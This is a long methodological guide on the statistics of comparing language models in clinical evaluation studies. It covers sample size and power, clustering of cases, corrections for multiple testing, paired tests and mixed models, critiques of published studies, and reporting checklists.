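| 0.37 points | 80% | 0.41 points | 1.1 times |
| 0.50 points | 97% | 0.51 points | 1.0 times |

The average estimate over all the studies is correct. The overstatement comes from selecting the significant ones, which happens when journals prefer positive results or researchers write up only the comparisons that reached significance. The overstatement is largest when power is low. The average significant estimate is nearly the same for a true lead of 0.1 as for one of 0.2, so a reader can't infer the true lead from it.

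The 0.37-point lead in the invented example could therefore reflect a true lead of that size, or a smaller one in a sample that happened to favor the leading model. A team planning a follow-up study should not use 0.37 as the expected difference, because the new study would be too small if the true lead is 0.2.

### Power calculated after the study

Reviewers sometimes ask for the power of a finished study, and researchers often calculate it by treating the observed difference as the true one. This *observed power* depends only on the p-value. If an estimate is z standard errors from zero, its observed power is approximately the probability that a normal variable with mean z and standard deviation 1 exceeds 1.96. A p-value of 0.05 gives 50%. The U test's p-value of 0.11 for the invented ratings gives 36%, and the paired lead of 2.80 standard errors gives 80%.

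A non-significant result therefore always comes with low observed power, so calling the study underpowered on that basis only repeats that the result was not significant. Schmidt and colleagues compare two results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. One is a ratio of 0.86 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is a ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The first interval is too wide to tell us much, while the second all but rules out a relevant difference.

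Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, documented that calculating power from the observed difference was widespread and argued that its logic is flawed. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still lists it as a common error. Kotawala's *resolution ratio*, the number of cases in a study divided by the number needed for 80% power at the observed gap, has the same limitation, as Kotawala acknowledges for a single comparison. The ratio is meant to show how large a benchmark should be, not whether a result is true. After a study, the confidence interval shows which differences remain possible. Calculating power is still sensible for a difference chosen on clinical grounds, especially when planning the next study.

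### The number of sources matters too

The formulas above treat every case as independent. If questions share a source, such as a patient scenario, the number of sources can matter more than the number of questions. In Qiu's study, a model's score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. For programming, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

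Qiu used pilot data from 15 original maths questions to estimate how similar the problems from one source were, and predicted that concentrating on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured figure on other questions was 3.52. The standard design effect gave only 2.77 because it doesn't account for the limited pool of problems. For programming, public results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Results from three systems predicted it nearly as well.

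Qiu recommends labelling each problem's source, estimating the similarity from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources, and choosing the cheapest design that is precise enough. If a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 maths problems, it can use 50 templates with two problems each, which gives 3.9 points. Using 20 templates with five problems each gives 6.4 points, and doubling the number of problems per template would lower that by only about 2%.

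These figures are for one model's score. A paired comparison usually loses less precision, but can still lose a substantial amount. If the thirty invented cases came from ten scenarios and the differences between the models had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable lead would rise from 0.37 to 0.46 points. Researchers writing thirty questions should therefore base them on thirty patients rather than ten.

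### A cutoff of fifty cases

In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies and judged 11 (35%) too small because they had fewer than 50 cases. Those 11 studies had between 7 and 44 cases. The reviewers say these small samples led to insufficient power and wide confidence intervals, but they do not mention a power calculation for any study.

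The concern is justified for the smallest studies. In one, GPT-4o chose the right antibiotic for all seven patients, but a model that is wrong for a third of patients would do this about 6% of the time. But a general cutoff of fifty cases ignores the design and the outcome. Thirty paired cases with the spread of the invented ratings can detect a difference of 0.37 points, while 60 separate cases per model can detect only a difference of 0.46 or more, yet the cutoff would class only the first study as too small. The 35% is therefore the share of studies below the cutoff, and the share that could not answer their own question could be higher or lower.

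### Practical options

The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it from 0.37 to 0.18 points takes 120 cases instead of 30. Giving both models the same cases and comparing their scores case by case reduces the number needed. Across 40 comparisons on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

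Keeping the full rating scale also takes no extra work, and a yes/no split would double the number of invented cases needed. The evidence for making scales finer is less clear. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used language models to judge other models' answers on a standard benchmark. Real differences between the systems accounted for 4.8% of the score variance with a general 0–5 scale, and 8.4% with a template that had a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions. However, the smallest detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points, and the study can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the reference answers. Clinicians may also be unable to distinguish ten levels of quality consistently.

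Adding raters can reduce error that remains however many cases are used. With thirty questions and a single judge, Anand's smallest detectable differences were 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. (These are 1.96 standard errors; for 80% power they would be 0.83 to 1.77.) Even with unlimited questions they would fall only to between 0.40 and 1.09, because a judge's preference for one system's style affects the scores on every question. Anand studied language models as judges, but the same arithmetic applies to a single clinician with a consistent preference. A second clinician halves the variance due to such preferences.

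Small studies can be pooled if they compare the same models on the same kind of scale. Three studies with thirty paired cases each could together detect a difference of about 0.21 points. The pool has to include the non-significant studies, because the significant ones alone would overstate the difference. Gorenshtein and colleagues planned to pool the studies they reviewed but could not, because the populations, models and outcomes differed too much and many studies used scales invented for that study.

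If none of this is feasible, the researchers can present the study as exploratory. They can report the interval, name the smallest difference the study could have detected, and treat any lead as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

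## Comparing several models on several scales

Most clinical comparisons cover more than two models and more than one rating scale. Comparing five models in pairs on three scales, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, takes thirty tests (10 pairs × 3 scales). If the models are equally good on every scale, each test has a 5% chance of a significant result, so there will be 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

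The expected number of false positives is 1.5 however the tests are related, but the 79% chance of at least one is too high because the tests overlap. A set of cases that happens to suit one model improves all four of its comparisons at once. For five equal models with normally distributed scores, the ten tests on a single scale give at least one false positive in 29% of studies, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. Three unrelated scales would raise the 29% to 64%, and scales on which clinicians give similar ratings would raise it less. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models on 400 shared questions 2,000 times. The six uncorrected tests gave at least one false positive in 19% of the repeats, which is below the 26% expected from independent tests but almost four times the intended 5%.

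### Three corrections

A *family* is the set of tests that a correction covers, and the *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The *Bonferroni* correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests and compares each result with 0.05. This keeps the familywise error rate at 5% or below, regardless of how the tests are related.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and can find more real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The differences before that point are significant.

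The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The analyst multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides the result by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. The largest p-value for which this gives 0.05 or less is significant, and so is every smaller one. At this usual limit of 5%, about one in twenty significant results can be expected to be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some forms of positive correlation.

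Model B's lead over A in the invented data had a signed-rank p-value of 0.016. As the smallest of three p-values, it becomes 0.049 under Holm and stays significant. As the smallest of four, it becomes 0.065 and does not. Suppose instead that the clinicians had rated the same answers on four more scales, with these p-values for B's lead:

| Scale | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
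|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Completeness | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Overall quality (the original ratings) | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.027 |
| Clarity | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| Empathy | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

One scale is significant after Bonferroni correction, three after Holm and four after Benjamini-Hochberg. The original rating is now significant under Holm's correction for five tests because two scales with smaller p-values passed first, so its p-value is multiplied by three instead of five.

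Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. With a Bonferroni correction for thirty tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0017, and the smallest lead that thirty paired cases can detect with 80% power rises from 0.37 to about 0.52 points. Keeping it at 0.37 would take about twice as many cases. It is easier to run fewer tests. *Statistical Gems and Cautions*, a journal's advice to its authors, recommends choosing a single primary outcome in the protocol. A hospital that already uses one model and wants to know whether any of four others is better on one scale needs four tests instead of thirty.

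### Overall tests

Many papers first run a single test of whether the models differ at all. The *Kruskal-Wallis test* does this when each model is scored on different cases. It ranks all the scores together, as the Mann-Whitney test does, and measures how far each model's average rank is from the overall average.

The *Friedman test* is for ratings of the same cases. It ranks the models within each case, so a case that is hard for every model does not affect the result. For k models and n cases without ties, the statistic is:

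Friedman statistic = 12 × n / (k × (k + 1)) × Σ(average rank − (k + 1)/2)²

If five models had average ranks of 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 over thirty cases, the Friedman statistic would be 12 × 0.9, or 10.8. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, here 4, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Software applies the correction needed for ties.

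*Cochran's Q* does the same for yes/no outcomes:

Q = k × (k − 1) × Σ(model's passes − average passes)² / Σ(passes on the case × failures on the case)

A case that every model passes or every model fails adds nothing to the denominator of Q. In the invented data, B has 20 acceptable answers and A has 15, and the models differ on 7 cases, so Q is 2 × 1 × (2.5² + 2.5²)/7, or 3.57.

With only two models, each overall test turns into one that the invented data have already been through:

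| Overall test | Scores it suits | Equivalent for two models | p-value for the invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal-Wallis | Ratings, separate cases | Mann-Whitney U | 0.11 |
| Friedman | Ratings, same cases | Sign test, normal approximation | 0.013 |
| Cochran's Q | Yes/no, same cases | McNemar's test, normal approximation | 0.059 |

A significant overall test does not show which models differ, and the pairwise tests that follow it still need their own correction. If four models are equal and a fifth is much worse, the overall test will nearly always be significant, but uncorrected tests of the six pairs among the equal models will still produce at least one false positive in about a fifth of studies. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive whether or not the overall test is run, so researchers interested only in particular pairs can skip the overall test.

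Dunn's test is usually used to compare pairs of models after a Kruskal-Wallis test. It ranks the scores from all the models together, so adding another model to the study can change the unadjusted p-value for A against B. Signed-rank tests avoid this because each test uses only the two models being compared. They also account for both models being scored on the same cases. Holm's correction then adjusts the p-values for the number of pairs.

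### One regression for six models

A mixed model with an offset for each case replaces the separate tests with a single regression:

score = overall average + effect of the language model + case offset + residual

The case offset is a *random effect*, so the regression estimates how much the cases vary in difficulty. With complete data and one score per answer, the regression gives the same result as repeated-measures analysis of variance, and with two models the F statistic is the square of the paired t. The mixed model is more useful when some ratings are missing or several clinicians rate each answer. An ordinal version avoids assuming equal steps between ratings.

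In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the overall test had a false-positive rate of 5.2%, and pairwise tests with a Bonferroni correction had a familywise error rate of 4.2%. The real data were multiple-choice answers from six small open models to 1,497 shared questions. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, and the overall test was significant (p = 0.0005). Mandujano Reyes also ran a Friedman test as a check and got the same p-value. The p-values had to match because, with right-or-wrong answers, the ranks within a question are just the scores on a different scale, so the agreement is no evidence that the regression suits such data.

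Of the fifteen pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after Bonferroni or Holm. Only the two pairs with the largest gaps differed significantly in the mixed model. In these, Mistral-7B-v0.1 (29.1%) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (27.8%) each scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (23.8%), the lowest scorer. The lead of Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Yi-6B (25.3%) was significant in the paired tests, but its p-value in the mixed model was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. The paired tests calculate a standard error for each pair, while this mixed model uses one for all of them, which is enough to change a borderline result. No model differed significantly from its neighbour in the ranking, and nearly 1,500 questions were not enough to show which of the top four was best, so thirty cases will rarely be enough to rank five models.

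### Corrected tests and uncorrected intervals

Papers often correct their p-values but not their confidence intervals, so the two can contradict each other. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) tested how well 19 models assigned 546 descriptions of symptoms to one of five specialties. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 descriptions, and the reverse was true on 6. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.035, the second smallest of four, so Holm's correction multiplied it by three, to 0.104. That is above 0.05, but the uncorrected bootstrap interval for Gemini's lead, 0.4 to 3.9 percentage points, excluded zero.

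Ali and colleagues correctly explain that they had not adjusted the interval for multiple testing. The simplest adjustment is to raise the confidence level from 95% to 100% − 5%/m for m comparisons, which matches the Bonferroni correction. For four comparisons the level is 98.75%, and the textbook paired interval for Gemini's lead runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points. Holm's method has no equally simple interval. In the invented data, allowing for three comparisons widens the interval for B's lead from 0.10 to 0.63 points to 0.03 to 0.70 points.

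Even the correction for four tests may be too lenient. Gemini had the highest accuracy of the five chatbots and Grok the lowest, so their gap was the largest of the ten pairwise gaps. If Ali and colleagues chose this pair because of its ranking, the correction needs to cover at least ten tests, and a Bonferroni correction for ten gives an adjusted p-value of 0.35.

The same disagreement appeared on a larger scale in a pilot study of summarisation. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, asked six models to summarise eight abstracts about yeast, using a plain prompt and six variations. This gave 48 paired differences for each variation. For 60 combinations of prompt, metric and reference text, they ran signed-rank tests with Holm's correction and calculated uncorrected 95% bootstrap intervals for the median difference. Every combination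 that passed the corrected test also had an interval that excluded zero, but 30% of the combinations that were significant by either method were significant only by the interval.

Jaaouine and King sensibly counted a result only if both methods agreed, which in practice meant relying on the corrected test. They credit that test with preventing overstatement. Their design does not show how much of the 30% comes from the correction, because the two methods also differ in what they compare. The interval concerns the median, and the signed-rank test uses all the differences. Neither method accounts for the 48 differences coming from only eight abstracts, so some results that passed both may also be overstated.

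### Seven models on the same cases

Two clinical studies, each comparing seven models, used tests that assume each model answered different cases, although every model answered the same ones. The larger study, *Evaluating LLMs in non-metastatic melanoma care* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used 59 vignettes that the researchers wrote from real patients with skin cancer. Five oncologists rated every answer from 1 to 6 on three qualities, including how accurately the model staged the cancer. The researchers ran Kruskal-Wallis tests, which they describe as suitable for independent models, followed by Dunn's test with a Bonferroni correction.

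The published confidence intervals also appear too narrow. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.56 for staging with a standard deviation of 1.12, and its interval extends 0.13 points on either side of the mean. With 59 cases, it should extend about 0.29. The published width matches a sample of 295 scores, which is 59 cases times five oncologists. But the oncologists agreed almost perfectly on staging (kappa = 0.9), so four of the five ratings for each case added very little information.

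At the top of the table, GPT-5.2 led Gemini-3.1 by 0.31 points on staging. A t-test that treats the 295 ratings per model as independent gives a p-value of 0.002, or 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction for 21 pairs of models. If each of the 59 cases counts as one observation per model, the p-value is 0.17 before any correction. A paired test on the 59 cases would be significant if the correlation between the two models' scores were above about 0.5, and would remain significant after the correction if it were above about 0.8. Wu and colleagues do not report this correlation. They state that all the models differed significantly from each other on staging, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 4.74 for GLM-5 and 4.60 for Qwen3.5-Plus. A t-test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.28 even with all 295 ratings per model treated as independent.

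A matching analysis would average the five ratings of each answer, giving a table of 59 cases by seven models for each quality. A Friedman test on each table and signed-rank tests on pairs of models, with Holm's correction, would then count each case once. A mixed model could keep the individual ratings if it included offsets for the case, the oncologist and each combination of case and model.

In the headache study, Chen and colleagues gave seven models the same 13 published cases and compared the scores with one-way analysis of variance, another method for separate groups. Scores depended heavily on the case, and two cases got very low ratings throughout. The one-way analysis treats these differences as random noise, which may partly explain why the researchers found no significant difference between models on four of the six qualities. Averaging the three specialists' scores and running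 a Friedman test or a repeated-measures analysis of variance on the 13 by 7 grid would remove this noise.

Chen and colleagues then used *Tukey's test*, which compares all pairs and keeps the familywise error rate at 5% for one scale. But they had six qualities and two styles of prompting, which made twelve families of 21 pairs. If the families were independent and no models differed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. ChatGPT-4o's lead over Grok-3 in diagnostic accuracy, which the abstract mentions first, had a p-value of 0.0488 and would not remain significant after a correction for twelve families. Two differences in how much useful extra information the answers contained, with p-values of 0.0009 and 0.0035, would remain significant.

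### Leaving exploratory comparisons uncorrected

Some statisticians and epidemiologists argue against correcting at all. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that reducing false positives always means missing more real findings. He thought corrections make sense only if chance is the default explanation for everything in the data, and that this assumption conflicts with the purpose of empirical research. In his view, scientists should follow up leads even though some will turn out to be wrong. In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), Thomas Perneger added the practical objection that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. He thought it was usually enough to describe which tests they ran and why. The invented data seem to support Perneger, because the same thirty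 pairs of ratings give a significant result when corrected for three tests but not for four.

Frane (2020) answers these points in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*. Skipping the correction misses fewer real findings, but so would testing at the 20% level, and the proper remedy is a larger sample. If that is not feasible, Frane recommends that researchers make no claims until a bigger study has confirmed the trend. Corrections do not assume that every null hypothesis is true, and without correction two true ones are enough to nearly double the chance of at least one false positive. Bonferroni and similar methods also support conclusions about each individual comparison. Switching from p-values to confidence intervals does not avoid the problem, as the Gemini interval illustrates.

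The argument about missed findings is strongest when a false positive does little harm. If a team screens ten models to choose three for a larger trial, a false positive wastes some clinicians' time, while a false negative may exclude the best model. If a hospital will buy the winner, a false positive does much more harm. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, treat the whole dispute as a question of context and the consequences of errors.

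Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, argue that researchers should correct if, and only if, they give some results more emphasis because of their small p-values. This rule accounts for much of the disagreement. The family is the set of tests from which they picked those results. Researchers who report all thirty comparisons in equal detail and recommend no model need no correction. If they choose to report in the abstract that model B was best for clarity because that result was significant, they have to correct for every comparison they could have chosen instead.

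The rule also answers Perneger's objection. If the clinicians had named overall quality as their main scale before rating anything, the p-value of 0.016 would need no correction for the other scales, because they would have reported that result whether or not it was significant. If they singled it out from five scales because it was significant, it does need that correction, because a significant result on any of the other four could have been reported as the main finding instead.

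The choice of family can change the result in real studies too. *Cross-Domain Robust Pruning for Polyp Segmentation* tests a way of shrinking networks that outline bowel polyps in medical images. Its family of three prespecified comparisons were all significant after Holm's correction, with p-values of 0.006, 0.020 and 0.020. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction across a wider exploratory family of 36 tests, only one of the three remained significant, and the p-values of the other two rose to 0.084.

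Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that "emphasis" is open to interpretation and that researchers can convince themselves afterwards that they always meant to focus on the significant result. Registering a protocol before the ratings begin is the best protection against this. Readers may also pick out the significant results from a table that gives every result equal weight, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest printing corrected p-values next to the raw ones.

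## Writing up the result

Readers can judge a comparison of two models only if the researchers say how they made it. For a study of about thirty cases, the paper should cover these points:

| Topic | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Their source, who wrote or selected them, what the team left out, and the reason for the number | The choice of cases determines which patients the result applies to |
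| Unit of analysis | How many patients or scenarios lie behind the scores | Ninety ratings may come from only thirty cases |
| Design | Whether both models answered the same cases | The right test depends on it |
| Raters | Number, expertise and instructions, whether they knew which model wrote each answer, how the team combined their ratings, and how well they agreed | Raters may favour a model they recognise, and poor agreement makes scores noisy |
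| Model | Exact version, route of access, dates and settings | Companies update models without changing the name |
| Prompts and runs | Full prompt, whether each case had its own conversation, number of runs and how the team combined them | Answers vary between prompts and runs, and a team could report only the best ones |
| Primary comparison | Models, scale and test, and when the team fixed them | A team that chooses afterwards can pick the most striking result |
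| Test | Name, exact or approximate, one-sided or two-sided, treatment of ties and zeros, software version | The same test can give several p-values |
| Difference | Estimate, 95% interval and the method behind the interval | A p-value does not give the size of a difference |
| Number of tests | Every test, including those left out of the paper, and any correction | More tests produce more false positives |
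| Scores | Every rating for every case | Anyone can then repeat the analysis or run a better one |

Some of these seemingly minor details change the numbers. For the invented data, the signed-rank test's p-value ranges from 0.012 to 0.017, depending on the method and how ties are treated. Prompt wording can matter even more. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) cites a radiology study in which asking a model to "calculate" a liver risk category instead of "determine" it changed the output substantially.

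### A study of four chatbots

In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok 54 questions about family planning, pregnancy and breastfeeding in women with rheumatic diseases. Ten rheumatologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety and completeness. The researchers ran Friedman tests, then signed-rank tests with a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs of chatbots. Both tests suit the paired design. The researchers also published the questions and the full answers.

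The paper describes Grok's version only as the latest from 2026, so nobody can tell later which model the researchers tested. They asked each chatbot to report its own version and settings, but chatbots often lack this information and may answer wrongly. They also put all 54 questions to each chatbot in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Park and colleagues recommend a separate request for each standalone question.

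When Vossen and colleagues describe the ratings, they do not state whether the rheumatologists knew which chatbot had written each answer. Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, describes a stricter procedure. The doctors did not know which model had produced a response and saw the cases in random order, and 100 of the 500 cases were used to measure agreement between doctors.

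A paper should also state whether an intraclass correlation (ICC) refers to one rater or to the average of all of them. Vossen and colleagues report ICCs of 0.50 to 0.69 for Gemini's answers and call this moderate to good reliability, but the F statistics in the same table show that these values describe the average of all ten ratings. For a single rater, the ICC for accuracy is (2.016 − 1)/(2.016 + 9), or 0.09, so any two rheumatologists barely agreed on which answers were better. If only two of them had rated the answers, the ICC of their average would be about 0.17.

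They also report Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, as a measure of agreement. The degrees of freedom are 9, one less than the number of raters, so the software must have ranked the ten rheumatologists on each question. Measuring agreement would require ranking the 54 questions for each rheumatologist instead. A high W then means that some rheumatologists were consistently stricter than others, which is a form of disagreement. DeepSeek has the highest W on all three scales, which the researchers take as a sign of consensus, but its ICCs for accuracy and completeness are the lowest of the four chatbots.

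### Publishing every score

Two other results in the rheumatology study are hard to interpret without the individual scores. The paper gives DeepSeek's mean accuracy as 4.12 but its 95% interval as 4.26 to 4.38, which does not contain the mean. The 4.12 is probably a misprint for 4.32, the middle of the interval. Grok averaged 3.75 and Gemini 3.46, yet Gemini has the higher average rank in the Friedman test (2.20 against 1.94, where higher is better). Both can be true if Gemini narrowly beat Grok on many questions and did much worse on others, but a labelling error could also explain the figures. A table with each chatbot's average score on each of the 54 questions would let readers check both results.

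The scores for thirty cases take almost no space to publish. Those from the invented study fit in a grid of 16 cells, which is enough for a reader to run every paired and unpaired test in the earlier sections. If three clinicians rate both models, the data fill 180 spreadsheet rows, with columns for the case, scenario, clinician, model and rating. The team can share the ratings even if privacy rules prevent it from sharing the case texts.

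### Two versions of the same results

This paragraph about the invented data follows a common pattern:

> Model B had a slightly higher mean rating than Model A (3.83 ± 0.95 vs 3.47 ± 0.86), but the difference was not statistically significant (Mann-Whitney U test, p > 0.05). The proportion of acceptable answers was also similar (67% vs 50%, p > 0.05). The two models performed comparably on clinical cases.

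The next version assumes that the clinicians did not know which model had written each answer, and that the team chose its primary outcome and a margin of 0.3 points before the rating began:

> Both models answered the same 30 cases. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each answer agreed on one rating for it from 1 to 5. Our primary outcome, fixed in advance, was the mean difference in rating (B minus A). B scored higher on 11 cases, lower on 2 and the same on 17. Its mean rating was 0.37 points higher (95% t interval 0.10 to 0.63; exact two-sided paired permutation test, p = 0.017). The secondary outcome was the proportion of acceptable answers (rated 4 or 5). B gave 20 and A gave 15, a difference of 17 percentage points (95% Bonett-Price interval −2 to 33; McNemar mid-p = 0.07). We ran no other tests. The data do not show whether B's lead exceeds 0.3 points, the smallest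 difference that our clinicians consider important. The two models' ratings differed on 13 cases, and swapping the ratings on one of them could raise the primary p-value to 0.063. The supplement contains all 60 ratings.

The second version uses a paired test because both models answered the same cases. The p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.017, so readers could suspect that the team searched for a significant result. Stating the design and the primary outcome first shows that the team had a reason for choosing the test. A signed-rank test would also be defensible, but the permutation test examines the mean difference, which is what the interval describes, and it needs no special rule for the 17 zero differences, because changing the sign of a zero has no effect.

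The second version reports the difference and its interval instead of the two means with their "±" values. The first version does not define "±". For B it could be the standard deviation (0.95), the standard error (0.17) or the margin of a 95% interval (0.35), none of which measures the uncertainty of B's lead.

The counts of 11, 2 and 17 show how many cases were tied, which a mean difference does not, and let a reader run a sign test by hand.

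The first version describes 67% and 50% as "similar" because the p-value is above 0.05. The second gives the confidence interval instead, labels the outcome as secondary and reports it even though the difference is not significant. It also states that the team ran no other tests, which helps readers judge how many false positives to allow for. A team that had also compared the models on clarity and empathy could not say this and would have to report those tests.

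The last few sentences name the cases that the result depends on and state what the study is too small to settle. This is more useful than a general remark in the discussion that the sample was small.

### Phrases to avoid

Researchers often describe a p-value of 0.07 as a "trend towards significance". This wording suggests that the p-value would keep falling if the study continued, which is likely only if there is a real difference. If the models are equally good, adding another thirty cases would raise the p-value above 0.07 about three times in four.

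Describing models' performance as "comparable" implies that they are equivalent, which requires an equivalence margin and a confidence interval for the difference that lies inside it. The abstract of Kocaman's paper says that the models tested "show comparable performance" on open-ended medical questions, but gives neither a margin nor an interval. Vossen and colleagues conclude from the overlapping intervals of DeepSeek and ChatGPT that there is no meaningful difference in accuracy, although only an interval for the difference could show that.

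Relative figures can also mislead. According to the same abstract, doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o "45% to 92% more often". If every comparison had a winner, 45% more often would mean 59 wins to 41 in 100 comparisons, and 92% would mean 66 to 34.

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "B showed a trend towards more acceptable answers (p = 0.07)" | "B gave 5 more acceptable answers in 30 cases (95% interval −2 to 33 percentage points), so it is unclear whether B is better on this outcome" |
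| "The models performed comparably (p = 0.11)", for separate cases | "The study did not detect a difference, but B's mean rating could be up to 0.84 points higher" |
| "There was no difference between the models" | "The estimated difference was 0.37 points (95% interval −0.10 to 0.84)", for separate cases |
| "B significantly outperformed A" | "B's mean rating was 0.37 points higher (95% interval 0.10 to 0.63)" |
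| "The difference would have been significant in a larger sample" | "A study with 80% power to detect a lead of 0.2 points would need about 100 paired cases" |
| "The intervals overlap, so the models do not differ" | The interval for the difference |
| "90 evaluations per model" | "30 cases, each rated by three clinicians" |
| "The model is safe" | "None of the 30 answers was harmful (one-sided 95% upper limit for the harm rate: 9.5%)" |
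| "p = NS" or "p > 0.05" | "p = 0.11" |
| "B is the best model for clinical questions" | "B (exact version, accessed on these dates) had the highest mean rating on these 30 cases" |

Vossen and colleagues infer from mean safety ratings above 4.1 that the chatbots generally avoid dangerous information. A mean can be that high even when a few answers are dangerous, so the number of answers that any rheumatologist rated 1 or 2 would be better evidence of safety.

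### What the reporting guidelines cover

Three checklists cover most medical studies of this kind. The broadest is TRIPOD-LLM. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items for any study that develops, adjusts or tests a language model in health care. MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues updated in 2025, deals only with how researchers identify, access, prompt and run a model. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 531 people rate its proposed items, as described in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*.

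| Subject | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Sample size, if the study uses patient data | No item | How the researchers determined the sample size |
| Statistical methods | How they compared performance with other models or humans | No item | Description of the statistical analysis |
| Intervals and effect sizes | Effect of limitations on statistical uncertainty | No item | No item |
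| Pairing, unit of analysis, multiple tests | No item | No item | No item |
| Repeated runs | Consistency of outputs, as part of prompt engineering | Number of attempts, how the researchers combined them, and reliability | Any evaluation of reproducibility |
| Raters | Qualifications, instructions and agreement | No item | Number, characteristics and whether they knew which chatbot they were rating |
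| Protocol | Only for studies in health care settings | No item | Required |
| Data | Availability of data and code | Prompts and, if feasible, the full script | All chatbot responses, and where to find the data and code |

CHART covers the statistics best, but its explanation of sample size could mislead. The panel wanted the sample size to include the number of independent chatbot responses. If two chatbots answer thirty questions three times each, there are 180 responses but only thirty questions. A paper should give both numbers.

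A researcher could write the misleading paragraph about the invented data and still complete any of the three checklists. CHART requires a description of the analysis, and "Mann-Whitney U test" meets that requirement even though it is the wrong test for the design. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for appraising quality, and Huo and colleagues say the same of CHART, so reviewers have to check separately whether the test fits the design.

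A fourth checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), has 44 items and covers more of the research process, including safety monitoring and use in clinics. One item concerns statistical analysis.

### What published studies report

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of December 2024. They compared the 124 studies published before TRIPOD-LLM appeared online on 25 July 2024 with the 122 published on or after that date.

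| Reported item | All studies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 68 of 246 (28%) | 27% | 29% |
| Date of access | 88 of 246 (36%) | 37% | 34% |
| Full prompts | 101 of 246 (41%) | 52% | 30% |
| Number of attempts per question | 56 of 246 (23%) | 27% | 18% |
| Whether human readers were blinded, and how | 20 of 47 (43%) | 50% | 38% |
| P-values corrected for multiple tests | 15 of 82 (18%) | 26% | 11% |
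| Statistical method for multiple comparisons | 11 of 82 (13%) | 18% | 9% |

The last two rows cover the 82 studies that compared three or more readers, whether models or people. The 11 studies in the last row used Cochran's Q, mixed models or generalized estimating equations, none of which replaces a correction for the number of tests. Four studies reported leaving out a correction because they were exploratory.

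Reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared. After Suh and colleagues corrected for 27 comparisons, the only significant change was a fall in the share of studies that gave full prompts, and part of that fall reflects a shift to printing examples of prompts, which rose from 26% to 40%. But the review can't show that the checklist had no effect. The share of studies that gave the exact model version rose by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 13. Suh and colleagues also point out that they sorted studies by publication date, so papers published soon after the checklist were probably written before it could be used. The review covers too short a period after MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared in September 2024 to test its effect, and it ends before CHART appeared in August 2025.

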